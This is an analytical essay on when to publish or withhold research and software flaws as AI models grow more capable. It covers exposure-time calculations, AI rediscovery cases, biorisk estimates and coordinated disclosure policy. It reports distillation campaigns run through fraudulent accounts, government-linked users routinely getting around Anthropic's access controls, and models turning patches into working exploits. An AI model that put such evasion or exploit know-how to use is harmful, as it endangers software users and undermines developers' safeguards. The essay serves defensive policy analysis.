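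A six-month hold is long compared with the current time between model releases. OpenAI has been releasing a numbered model about every two months, so a rival that waits six months for a method may miss the chance to use it in three releases. The hold gains nothing if the rival finds the method independently in the meantime.

This secrecy makes it harder for an outside author to estimate the effect of her paper. The leading companies have more unpublished methods than before, so at least one of them is more likely to know her method already. But they also learn less from each other, so if she has independently rediscovered one company's secret method, her paper reveals it to all the others. She can't easily find out whether this has happened, because a company that already uses the method has no reason to tell her.

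Secrecy should also slow developers trying to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that unshared methods could slow these developers substantially, but argues that they would still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some of its progress.

Those developers can now also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require knowing how the stronger model was built. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

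Companies can do this on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepMind had needed seven months to produce its answer to GPT-3. The two times aren't directly comparable, because collecting answers is only the start of training a model, but rivals no longer have to wait for a paper to start learning from a new model.

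Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic gives a detailed account of what it saw on its own service, but the company also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and its argument that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying helps the case for those restrictions. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

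Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it does more to help open-weight models catch up with the frontier than to bring the next frontier model nearer. It also gives researchers less reason to withhold a method solely to slow open-weight developers, because once a company uses the method in a public model, others can copy some of the resulting ability from the model's answers.

### The dispute over safety research

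Some people who work on AI safety think that nearly all insights about AI, including their own, should stay among researchers who trust each other. They see a race between learning to control a superintelligent AI and learning to build one, and think a paper does good only if it helps with control more than with building. Far more people and money are going into building, and a technique for understanding or steering a model is useful for both. They also think safety work has more steps that must be done in sequence, so slowing both efforts would still help.

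This strict view makes the forecast date irrelevant. If a paper helps developers more than it helps safety researchers, its author should withhold it whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. This holds even if the effect is tiny or the idea is already partly known, since drawing more attention to it can still do harm. The rule allows some exceptions, such as work on what goals an AI should have, which is of little use to someone who only wants a more capable model.

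Critics reply that AI companies seldom need safety researchers' ideas, because they already have more ideas than they can test. Evidence about which ideas work is more valuable to them. A speculative essay offers little of it, so they will probably ignore the essay. By the same reasoning, publishing a safety paper with convincing experiments on a large model calls for more caution than publishing an essay.

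A second reply is based on the relative size of the two groups. Suppose that ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that both groups are equally skilled. If every safety researcher worked on capabilities instead, capabilities work would speed up by about 10%. The accidental help from their safety papers should be smaller still. If a ban on publishing halved the pace of safety work, it would slow safety far more than capabilities. The halving is only an assumption, but the ban would slow capabilities more than safety only if secrecy hindered safety researchers very little.

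There is good reason to think secrecy would hinder safety researchers a lot. A developer can check a new training method by seeing whether test scores go up, but a researcher with a theory about when models deceive people has no such simple test and depends more on other people to find mistakes. Secrecy also makes it harder to draw university researchers into the field. Extra time before the next model is worth less if safety researchers get less done in it.

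The best-known counterexample is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, and OpenAI used it to turn a program that continued text into a popular assistant. How much this sped up AI is disputed, because companies already had strong reasons to make their models useful. But a count of researchers leaves out the customers and investment that more useful models can attract to the whole field. These can bring later models forward even if developers would soon have found the technique themselves.

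Cottier's estimates mostly support the critics, since he found that the leading developers would have gained little from other people's code. But his largest estimate is that Google and DeepMind gained six months from learning what GPT-3 could do. A safety paper could have a similar effect, even if its author didn't intend it, by showing that a change requiring few resources makes models much more capable. A paper on detecting deception is less likely to do this.

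*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that the leading companies' work increasingly concentrates on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and on testing before release. Companies that hold back commercially valuable methods are still publishing much of the research that, on the strict view, should stay private. They may do so partly for their reputation, but publishing it suggests they don't expect rivals to gain much from it.

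People still disagree about how much good current safety research does. Someone who thinks a paper will save safety researchers weeks and developers a day should want it published, but someone who thinks most safety research achieves nothing will object even to saving developers a day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes a narrower position than the strict view, suggesting that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of especially risky methods, such as those that let people train powerful models with fewer resources. An author could also apply that test to a safety paper by asking whether it contains such a method.

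## Estimating how much harm a delay would prevent

A paper on browser flaws won't bring the next model nearer, so its author can take the arrival date as given. She still needs to know what waiting would gain. A delay prevents harm only if attackers would have used the paper while nobody could stop them. To judge that, she needs three estimates besides the date:

- how likely someone is to rediscover the finding independently each month, before the new model arrives and after it
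- how much more damage an unskilled person could do with the finding once the model can help
- how long a defence takes, from the day somebody warns the defenders to the day most users have it

The rediscovery rate and the time needed to put a defence in place determine the exposure time, which is the period when attackers know of a weakness and the defence is not yet ready. By comparing her options in months of exposure, the author avoids having to guess how much money or how many lives would be lost each month.

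### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Defenders need six months to fix a weakness once they know of it. Attackers who haven't heard of it find it at a rate of 1% a month with today's models and 20% a month once they have a new one. (The rates are continuous, so 20% a month means an 18% chance of discovery in any one month.) Attackers may get the new model in nine months or in three.

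If the author publishes at once, attackers know on the first day and the fix arrives six months later, so the exposure time is six months.

If she warns the defenders privately and publishes after the fix, there is exposure only if attackers find the weakness themselves in the meantime. At each moment there is some chance that they already know, and adding up that chance over the six months gives the expected exposure. A month in which the chance is 5% throughout, for example, contributes 0.05 months. In symbols,

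expected exposure = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−R(t))) dt

Here T is the month the defence is ready, and R(t) is the discovery rate added up from the start to month t. The term e^(−R(t)) is the chance that attackers haven't found the weakness by month t.

With the model nine months away, the fix comes first and the rate stays at 1%:

6 − (1 − e^(−0.06)) / 0.01 = 0.18 months

That is about five days. With the model three months away, the rate is 1% for three months and 20% for the next three:

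[3 − (1 − e^(−0.03)) / 0.01] + [3 − e^(−0.03) × (1 − e^(−0.6)) / 0.2] = 0.045 + 0.811 = 0.86 months

Outcomes vary widely around the average. In the first case, attackers have a 6% chance of finding the weakness before the fix. In the second case, the chance is 47%, and when they do find it first, the exposure lasts almost two months on average.

The author could also say nothing for a year and then publish. The silent year adds 1.3 or 5.0 months of expected exposure, depending on when the model arrives. The defenders start work only when she publishes, which adds another six months.

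Some weaknesses have no fix. Over a 24-month period, publishing such a weakness results in the full 24 months of harm, while withholding it results in the amount given by the integral for T = 24.

| What the author does | Model in 9 months | Model in 3 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Warns defenders, publishes after the fix | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stays silent for a year, then publishes | 7.3 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
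| No fix exists, publishes at once | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| No fix exists, withholds for 24 months | 11.1 | 16.3 | 5.2 |

The forecast matters most where no defence exists or nobody tells the defenders. The arrival date affects expected exposure only during the months when attackers have the model, no defence is in place and the weakness is still secret. That period lasts at most three months if defenders are warned, but 15 or 21 months if there is no fix. A two-month fix would cut expected exposure to less than a day, whichever arrival date is right.

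The model's arrival date doesn't change the order of the options in this example. Warning defenders is best on either date, and staying silent for a year is worse than publishing at once. Where no fix exists, withholding prevents 12.9 months of exposure if the model is nine months away and 7.7 months if it is three months away. If the author thinks publication would do as much good as preventing ten months of exposure, she should withhold in the first case and publish in the second. She therefore needs to estimate the paper's benefits before she can use the forecast to decide.

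### How much the other inputs matter

Errors in the other inputs can matter as much as errors in the arrival date. If attackers using today's models already have a 5% chance of finding the weakness each month, the loss from warning defenders is 0.8 months even when the new model is nine months away, almost the same as if the model arrived six months earlier. Where no fix exists and the model is nine months away, raising the monthly chance after it arrives from 5% to 50% increases the loss from withholding from 5.7 months to 13.6, a larger change than the date causes.

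The estimate of exposure time should also allow for the time users take to install a fix. Suppose the maintainers release a fix after six months but users take another month to install it. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 has already built Firefox attacks by working backwards from fixes that had not reached users, so attackers may learn of the weakness from the fix itself. The extra month would then add to the exposure time. An author may therefore prevent more harm by helping the maintainers distribute a fix quickly than by improving her forecast.

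She should also run the calculation over the whole range of arrival dates. If three months and nine months are equally likely, the expected exposure after a warning is 0.5 months. Using the average date of six months gives only 0.2 months, because the model then arrives just as the fix does. Using the median forecast therefore understates the risk, since an early arrival adds much more exposure than a late one removes.

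The calculation makes staying silent look worse than it is in one respect, because defenders can use the new model too and may find the flaw before anyone warns them. It also treats every month at 20% as the same, but attackers with a new model would probably find the easy flaws within weeks and then make slower progress on the rest.

### Two near-simultaneous discoveries

Nobody has measured how often unpublished research in general is rediscovered. The most direct recent evidence comes from two cases in September 2026, in which AI agents and human researchers reached closely related results.

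The first case concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had studied them for almost a year as a private project, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The company set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after the first agents started. They proved that, under the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and moves smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite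 time.

Buckmaster published on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day. The two mathematicians had solved a version of the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with an outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, and then Navier–Stokes with one.

Four days is far faster than the example's rate of 20% a month, but few attackers could repeat the effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and that the model was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Willison calculates that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Euler result took much less, with nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours. The public had no access to the model and did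 not yet have access to the two mathematicians' work, so the relevant date was when OpenAI's staff could use the model.

Both teams also relied heavily on the same published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). An unpublished result that is one step beyond a well-known paper is easier to rediscover than one that needs several unpublished steps.

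The rumour may be the most important part for someone planning a disclosure. OpenAI didn't know the method but had reason to think a solution was within reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where knowing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough reason to send agents looking for it. A day later, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that researchers may stop sharing promising directions because a rumour can set off a huge AI effort.

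In the example, if news of the warning leaks on the first day and immediately raises the discovery rate to 20%, the expected exposure is 2.5 months. Without a leak, it is 0.9 months, even if the model arrives in three months. Announcing that "details of a serious browser flaw will follow in six months" could therefore do more harm than misjudging the model's arrival by half a year.

The second case is biological. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports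 on 20. One of these systems had a long row of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene, similar in layout to part of CRISPR, the system biologists use to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his doctoral work described "essentially the same finding". His group had studied such enzymes since 2022, according to *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on both disputes. Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings because his work is unpublished.

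The agents found a pattern in data that anyone could search, and an author should least expect to keep that kind of finding secret. Human scientists ran the laboratory tests, which showed that an infected cell copies the repeats into short RNA molecules. What the system does is still unknown. Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of them senior molecular biologists, so expert guidance may have contributed more than the announcement suggests.

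### Whether the discoveries were independent

In both cases, the human researchers had entered unpublished work into the company's own products. If that work reached the models, they did not rediscover anything independently, and the cases are weaker evidence of what a model can find unaided.

OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises an article in *Science*, reports that OpenAI later investigated and said the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Anthropic replied to Mestre that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations.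 According to 张, Anthropic also said that it had known of no earlier work describing the same discovery, and that Claude's own contribution was to recognise the enzymes as part of a larger system.

Neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claims to have proof that a company used his work. OpenAI's Euler result was different, which is some evidence that the company worked independently, since copying would more likely have produced the same theorem. But the companies hold the records that could settle the question, and their answers cover different things. A company that promises not to train on conversations could still study them in other ways. Research POP notes that a few specialists who keep discussing one unusual problem stand out in usage data, even when nobody looks at a complete result. That could reveal the kind of hint that started OpenAI's effort.

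This risk is easier to reduce than to estimate. An author can keep the finding out of commercial chatbots or use an open-weight model on her own machine. 张 also mentions a milder precaution from Sandra Laurentino, a biologist in Münster, who uses AI only to check code and first replaces her variable names with general labels.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, expects machines to overtake researchers repeatedly even if companies never see private data, because what humanity has already published is enough to work from. Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption, thinks agents are still poor at coming up with the questions that lead to discoveries. Both can be right, and together their views suggest that a secret is safer from rediscovery by AI if it answers a question nobody else has thought of. A browser flaw gets little of this protection,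 because every attacker already asks whether there is a way to break into the browser.

Neither case provides a monthly rate to put into the integral. Both became news because the results coincided, and nobody counts the unpublished findings that AI agents failed to reach in the same month. An author could get a rough figure for her own result by giving a model her starting question, without the answer, and recording how often it succeeds in, say, fifty attempts. Running the test on her own machine would keep her question private. If the model never succeeds, that is evidence only about that model under those settings, and a well-funded attacker could run far more attempts on a better one.

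### Asking a model what will happen

It would be easier to ask a chatbot whether anyone is likely to reach the same result within a year. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer questions like this. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked six models about those that came after each model's training data ended.

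The six models predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date about as accurately as a coin toss. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time and the best model 52.6%, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. The models were much better at choosing how an advance would come about. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79.2% of the time, but when it had to propose an approach without options, its proposals matched the real method poorly, scoring 3.3 out of 10.

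The questions are harder in one way than the author's question, which is when somebody else will see a result that she already knows is true. Many of them describe an altered version of a real finding, so a model has to distinguish what scientists found from something similar that they didn't find. In one pair about painkillers, GPT-5.4 answered no to the true finding and yes to the altered one.

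The models also predicted dates poorly. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late on average, and only 15% were within three months of the correct date. It predicted the painkiller result for November 2029, almost four years after the result appeared. Some of this lateness comes from the design of the test, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who gave sensible odds to later dates would look late. Even so, an author shouldn't rely on a chatbot's prediction that nobody else will find her result for two years.

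These results also don't show that models can't make the discoveries. Predicting that somebody will solve a problem is a different task from solving it, and Wu and colleagues didn't test what 10,000 agents could do in four days. The good scores on choosing an approach suggest that a model may make substantial progress once someone has asked it the right question and narrowed the possibilities.

### How much the model helps an unskilled user

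The worked example treats a month of exposure before the new model and a month after it as equally harmful. That understates the harm if the model lets many more people use what they read. The author can correct for this by giving the later months more weight. If each counts five times as much, publishing at once results in 6 weighted months of exposure when the model is nine months away and 18 when it is three months away. Warning defenders results in 0.2 and 4.1, respectively. With this weighting, the model's arrival date also affects the harm from publishing at once, which it didn't before.

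OpenAI's tests of Astra give some idea of the weight for software. Astra built working attacks for recent flaws about seven times as often as its predecessor. But success in the laboratory is only one part of a real attack, so a weight of seven would probably overstate the harm.

The figures for biology come mostly from expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with exceptional forecasting records, to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused catastrophe involving a pathogen. A catastrophe here means more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The experts' median was 0.3%, but rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top human team at solving problems in virology experiments. The forecasters' estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 essay.

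The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may be the wrong one to use for the next model. Most respondents expected AI to reach such benchmarks in 2030 or later, but in 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. If the condition has been met, 1.5% is the experts' estimate of the current risk, and the author needs to know how much further the next model would raise it.

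A more demanding scenario in the same survey gives a rough answer. In it, AI helps one in ten non-experts make influenza virus, drafts plausible attack plans and helps people obtain dangerous DNA. The experts put the yearly risk at 2.3% and the forecasters at 3%. These estimates are higher than those for the earlier condition by a factor of about 1.5 for the experts and more than 4 for the forecasters. Because the two groups disagree so much about the increase, and the event is too rare for anyone to check the forecasts, an author should try several weights.

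The survey covers the risk from all sources, and one paper usually accounts for very little of it. A rise of 1.2 percentage points a year is 0.1 points a month. If a paper were responsible for one hundredth of that rise (an invented share, for illustration), each month of delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With at least 100,000 deaths in such an epidemic, that is about one expected death prevented per month. The share could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and it can't be estimated from a survey of general risk.

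The experts also thought the risk would fall back close to where it started if companies that make DNA to order had to screen every request and AI developers had to put safeguards on their models. So some biological results that seem to belong in the "no fix exists" row may have a partial defence, whose T depends on lawmakers and suppliers.

Experimental results are less clear. When Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at five times, but the group without help scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. It isn't clear what the maximum possible score was. Meta found no significant benefit from its older Llama 3. Both trials measured planning on paper with models that are now far behind the frontier.

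More recent evidence differs on whose abilities to worry about. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapon development or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger in help for less-skilled people and states. Anthropic disclosed five suspicious cases that month, which it treated as evidence that users linked to governments were doing substantial research with both good and harmful uses, and routinely getting around its access controls. It did not treat the cases as evidence that help from Claude was creating an imminent biological threat. Two of them involved making dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Both sources are limited, since the survey records fears rather than cases and Anthropic can only count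 the users it catches. An author whose paper would help a trained virologist shouldn't assume that the risk begins when novices can follow it.

### Old tests and training cut-offs

Published tests can mislead an author who uses them for these estimates. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of ten points between tested models and the frontier, which equals about nine months of progress at the current rate. That doesn't count the time between the test and when someone reads about it. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. Among the 746 papers that state the test date and used a model with a score, the gap was only 3.5 points, or three months. The researchers had to estimate most of the dates, so the true gap for the whole literature is uncertain.

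Few papers give a reader enough information to correct for the gap. Only 18.4% of those available in full state the evaluation date, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models say whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. If an author reads that AI cannot turn a certain kind of description into a working protocol, she should check which model was tested, and with what settings, before using a low weight in her calculation. The same caution applies to the forecasting test by Wu and colleagues, because the newest model it included, GPT-5.4, came out six months before Astra.

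It might also seem safe to publish a paper between a model's training cut-off and its release, because the training data contains little or nothing from after the cut-off. GPT-5.4, for example, had a cut-off of August 2025 and was released in March 2026, so a paper that appeared in October 2025 would not have been in its data.

But a model can read a paper it never trained on. Many products let models search the web, and OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with a stored copy of the internet. Such a copy can be out of date, but updating it is far easier than retraining the model. A user can also paste the paper into the conversation, even with an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can see or refuse the request.

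A model also doesn't make full use of everything published before its cut-off. When Wu and colleagues let models search for older sources while answering questions about 500 of the advances, the models did better than they had from memory. The cut-off itself made little difference, as GPT-5.4 chose the right approach for 79.2% of the advances after its cut-off and about 83% of those before it. These results give little support to the idea that the cut-off is a barrier, though the questions test forecasting rather than how well a model can carry out a dangerous procedure from memory.

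Publishing just after a model's training cut-off can still keep novices from learning of an obscure result until a later model trains on it. A model that has learned a result in training may use it without being asked, for example by suggesting it to someone who doesn't know it exists. With search, a person or agent has to look for the paper or come across it. The delay gives no protection against attackers who follow the field, who are the most likely to be waiting for the result and will find it the day it appears.

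## Choosing between publishing at once, warning defenders first and withholding

Deciding what to do with a paper requires more than an estimate of exposure time. Two authors who agree about how dangerous a result is can still make opposite choices, because they disagree about how long it would stay secret or what defenders could do with it.

### Publishing at once

If an AI model will soon rediscover a result, withholding it mostly keeps it from people who would have used it well. Publishing at once reaches defenders the author would never think to warn, such as a hospital with an old copy of the affected software, and lets anyone with an idea for a fix work on it.

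Some AI researchers argued for publishing in 2019, when OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and published the code, arguing that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them noted that security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet for only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

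Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that these researchers borrowed a conclusion from computer security without checking whether it fits AI. In their framework, a publication helps attackers who can apply the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. It helps defenders if they did not already know of the danger, enough of them work on a solution, and a good solution exists and can reach the people at risk without too great a burden.

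Software flaws do well on this test, much better than Shevlane and Dafoe's other examples. Programmers can often write a patch (a corrected piece of code) within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them even without publication.

| Finding | What defenders could do | What stands in the way |
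|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Install a patch | Some users update late |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Give up master keys | Somebody has to change the locks in every building |
| How to make a new virus | Develop a vaccine | Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted vaccines for decades |
| Software that imitates a person's voice | Stop trusting voices on the telephone | People rely on voices to recognise each other |
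| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | Very little | A centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |

Locksmiths called the researcher who published the master-key method irresponsible. He came from computer security, and each side was following its own field's habits about publishing such methods.

An author who expects a model to find the result anyway should also consider who would be using the model. Shevlane and Dafoe think an author should count the chance that attackers will discover the result themselves, but not the chance that other researchers will publish it, because those researchers could use the same excuse and then everyone would publish. An author should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By this reasoning, the chance that a criminal will find the result with an open-weight model is a reason to publish, but the chance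 that a university group will use the same model to write the same paper is not. This is hard to accept if the other group has already submitted its paper, because a norm against publishing can no longer stop it.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect a paper to be most useful to people skilled enough to apply its findings but not to discover them, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone". With a stronger model, less skilled people can apply the paper, which is a reason to delay publishing it. More people can also make the discovery without the paper, which is a reason to publish. Unskilled people far outnumber skilled ones, so for software a new model probably brings more people into the zone than it takes out. For findings that need a laboratory, a new model may do little to change who can apply or discover them.

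An author can also publish the main idea, which is what experts gain most from, and withhold the code. This used to keep many potential attackers from using the result, because less skilled readers gain most from the code. It protects less once a model can write the code from the description.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security in a significant fraction of the cases where AI research could be misused. They didn't consider benefits of open science such as economic growth and faster discovery, so their conclusion doesn't by itself justify secrecy. But it does mean an author can't defend publishing a virology paper on the grounds that disclosing vulnerabilities works for browsers.

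### Three conditions for warning defenders first

Where a fix exists, coordinated disclosure keeps many of the benefits of publication and gives defenders a head start. In the earlier exposure example, it left less than a month of expected exposure, compared with six months for publishing at once. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions that it needs:

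- attackers do not already know of the flaw
- defenders can patch it faster than others rediscover it
- attackers need a long time to turn a released patch into an attack, so users can install it first

AI strains all of them.

Software flaws have become harder to keep secret. When Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in Linux, he agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute the system so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Another serious Linux flaw had become public about a week earlier, so more people than usual were probably looking. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*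 (2026) reports that, more generally, a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, though it gives no figure for the rate of rediscovery.

Defenders also have far more to patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

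Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that a well-staffed defender can keep up with the flaws AI models find. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after a search with Claude Opus 4.6. It then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the first search with that model led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* counts 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

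The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had also become much better at using them. It had built a system that searches the code, tests each suspected flaw and removes duplicates, and could run Mythos Preview in that system as soon as Mozilla got access. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how many attacks Mozilla prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

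Mozilla thinks that making software flaws easier to find will eventually favour defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work finding it, while a defender has to find them all. A program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender can find them all if finding them becomes easy. This is plausible for Firefox, though Mozilla admits it has not yet found every old flaw. A project with two volunteers can run the same search but can't fix hundreds of flaws in a month.

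Attackers also learn from patches by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see which code changed. This used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, according to Landolt and colleagues. Silvanovich goes further and calls zero time between patch and attack "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox from unreleased fixes, which supports her view. Because Firefox's code is public, Mozilla can do little to hide its fixes, but it can get them to users sooner. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September. Mozilla still restricts access to its reports on fixed flaws until most users have the update.

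Some programmers have concluded that embargoes no longer work. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now releases a fix after removing unneeded details from its public description. Tarreau can do this without waiting for anyone because he fixes his own software, but an outside researcher who skips the embargo publishes a flaw that nobody has fixed. In another message, Greg (2026) objects that giving up embargoes doesn't reduce maintainers' workload or get fixes in place, and that constant emergencies slow maintainers down. He would treat a flaw as an emergency only when necessary.

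### Shorter deadlines

A vendor that faces no deadline may leave a flaw unfixed for years, so researchers who warn a vendor usually say when they will publish. Ninety days' notice became the norm, but in November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter periods.

| | Time before publication | Extra time for users to install a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
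| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days before full technical details |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |

The two organisations disagree about whether to wait after a patch comes out. Silvanovich argues that waiting can give users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait so that users can install the patch before detailed attack instructions are public. The better policy depends on whether attackers have a model strong enough to work from the patch alone, since those without one may need the written explanation. The wait will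 therefore protect fewer people as open-weight models improve.

Anthropic also gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. Severity does affect how much damage each day of exposure causes, so vendors have good reason to fix the worst flaws first. But if a vendor misses the shorter deadline, a serious flaw becomes public without a patch sooner than a minor one would.

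A shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor patch faster. If attackers rediscover flaws at a rate of 20% a month, they have a 45% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days and an 18% chance within 30. But if the vendor still takes 90 days to patch, a 30-day deadline leaves its users exposed from day 30. Vendors raised this problem with Project Zero, so it is shortening its deadline in steps. They also warned that engineers might fix flaws with a close deadline before more serious ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

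Some flaws can't be fixed quickly. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require changing a technical standard. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer chips, and expects to make others. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article that calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs nationally and internationally. Coordination would help most with systems like these, which no single company can fix.

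### Giving defenders the new model first

An author can warn defenders about one flaw, but an AI developer can help them with many at once by giving them a new model before attackers get it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, from July 2026, analyses this choice as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

The developer moves first and chooses a window of W weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at the same time. The developer can also withhold the new model from both for the whole 48-week game.

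The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must either find the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. Every other action succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model, and a player who fails can try again the next week. Once an attack is ready, the attacker can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage at first and less as users install the patch. Full installation takes nine weeks, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days.

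The developer chooses the window with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − c × weeks the attacker goes without the new model

The defender's welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The constant c is the developer's loss from each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues solved the race from the last week backwards, so that each side plays its best reply to the other, and then compared every possible window.

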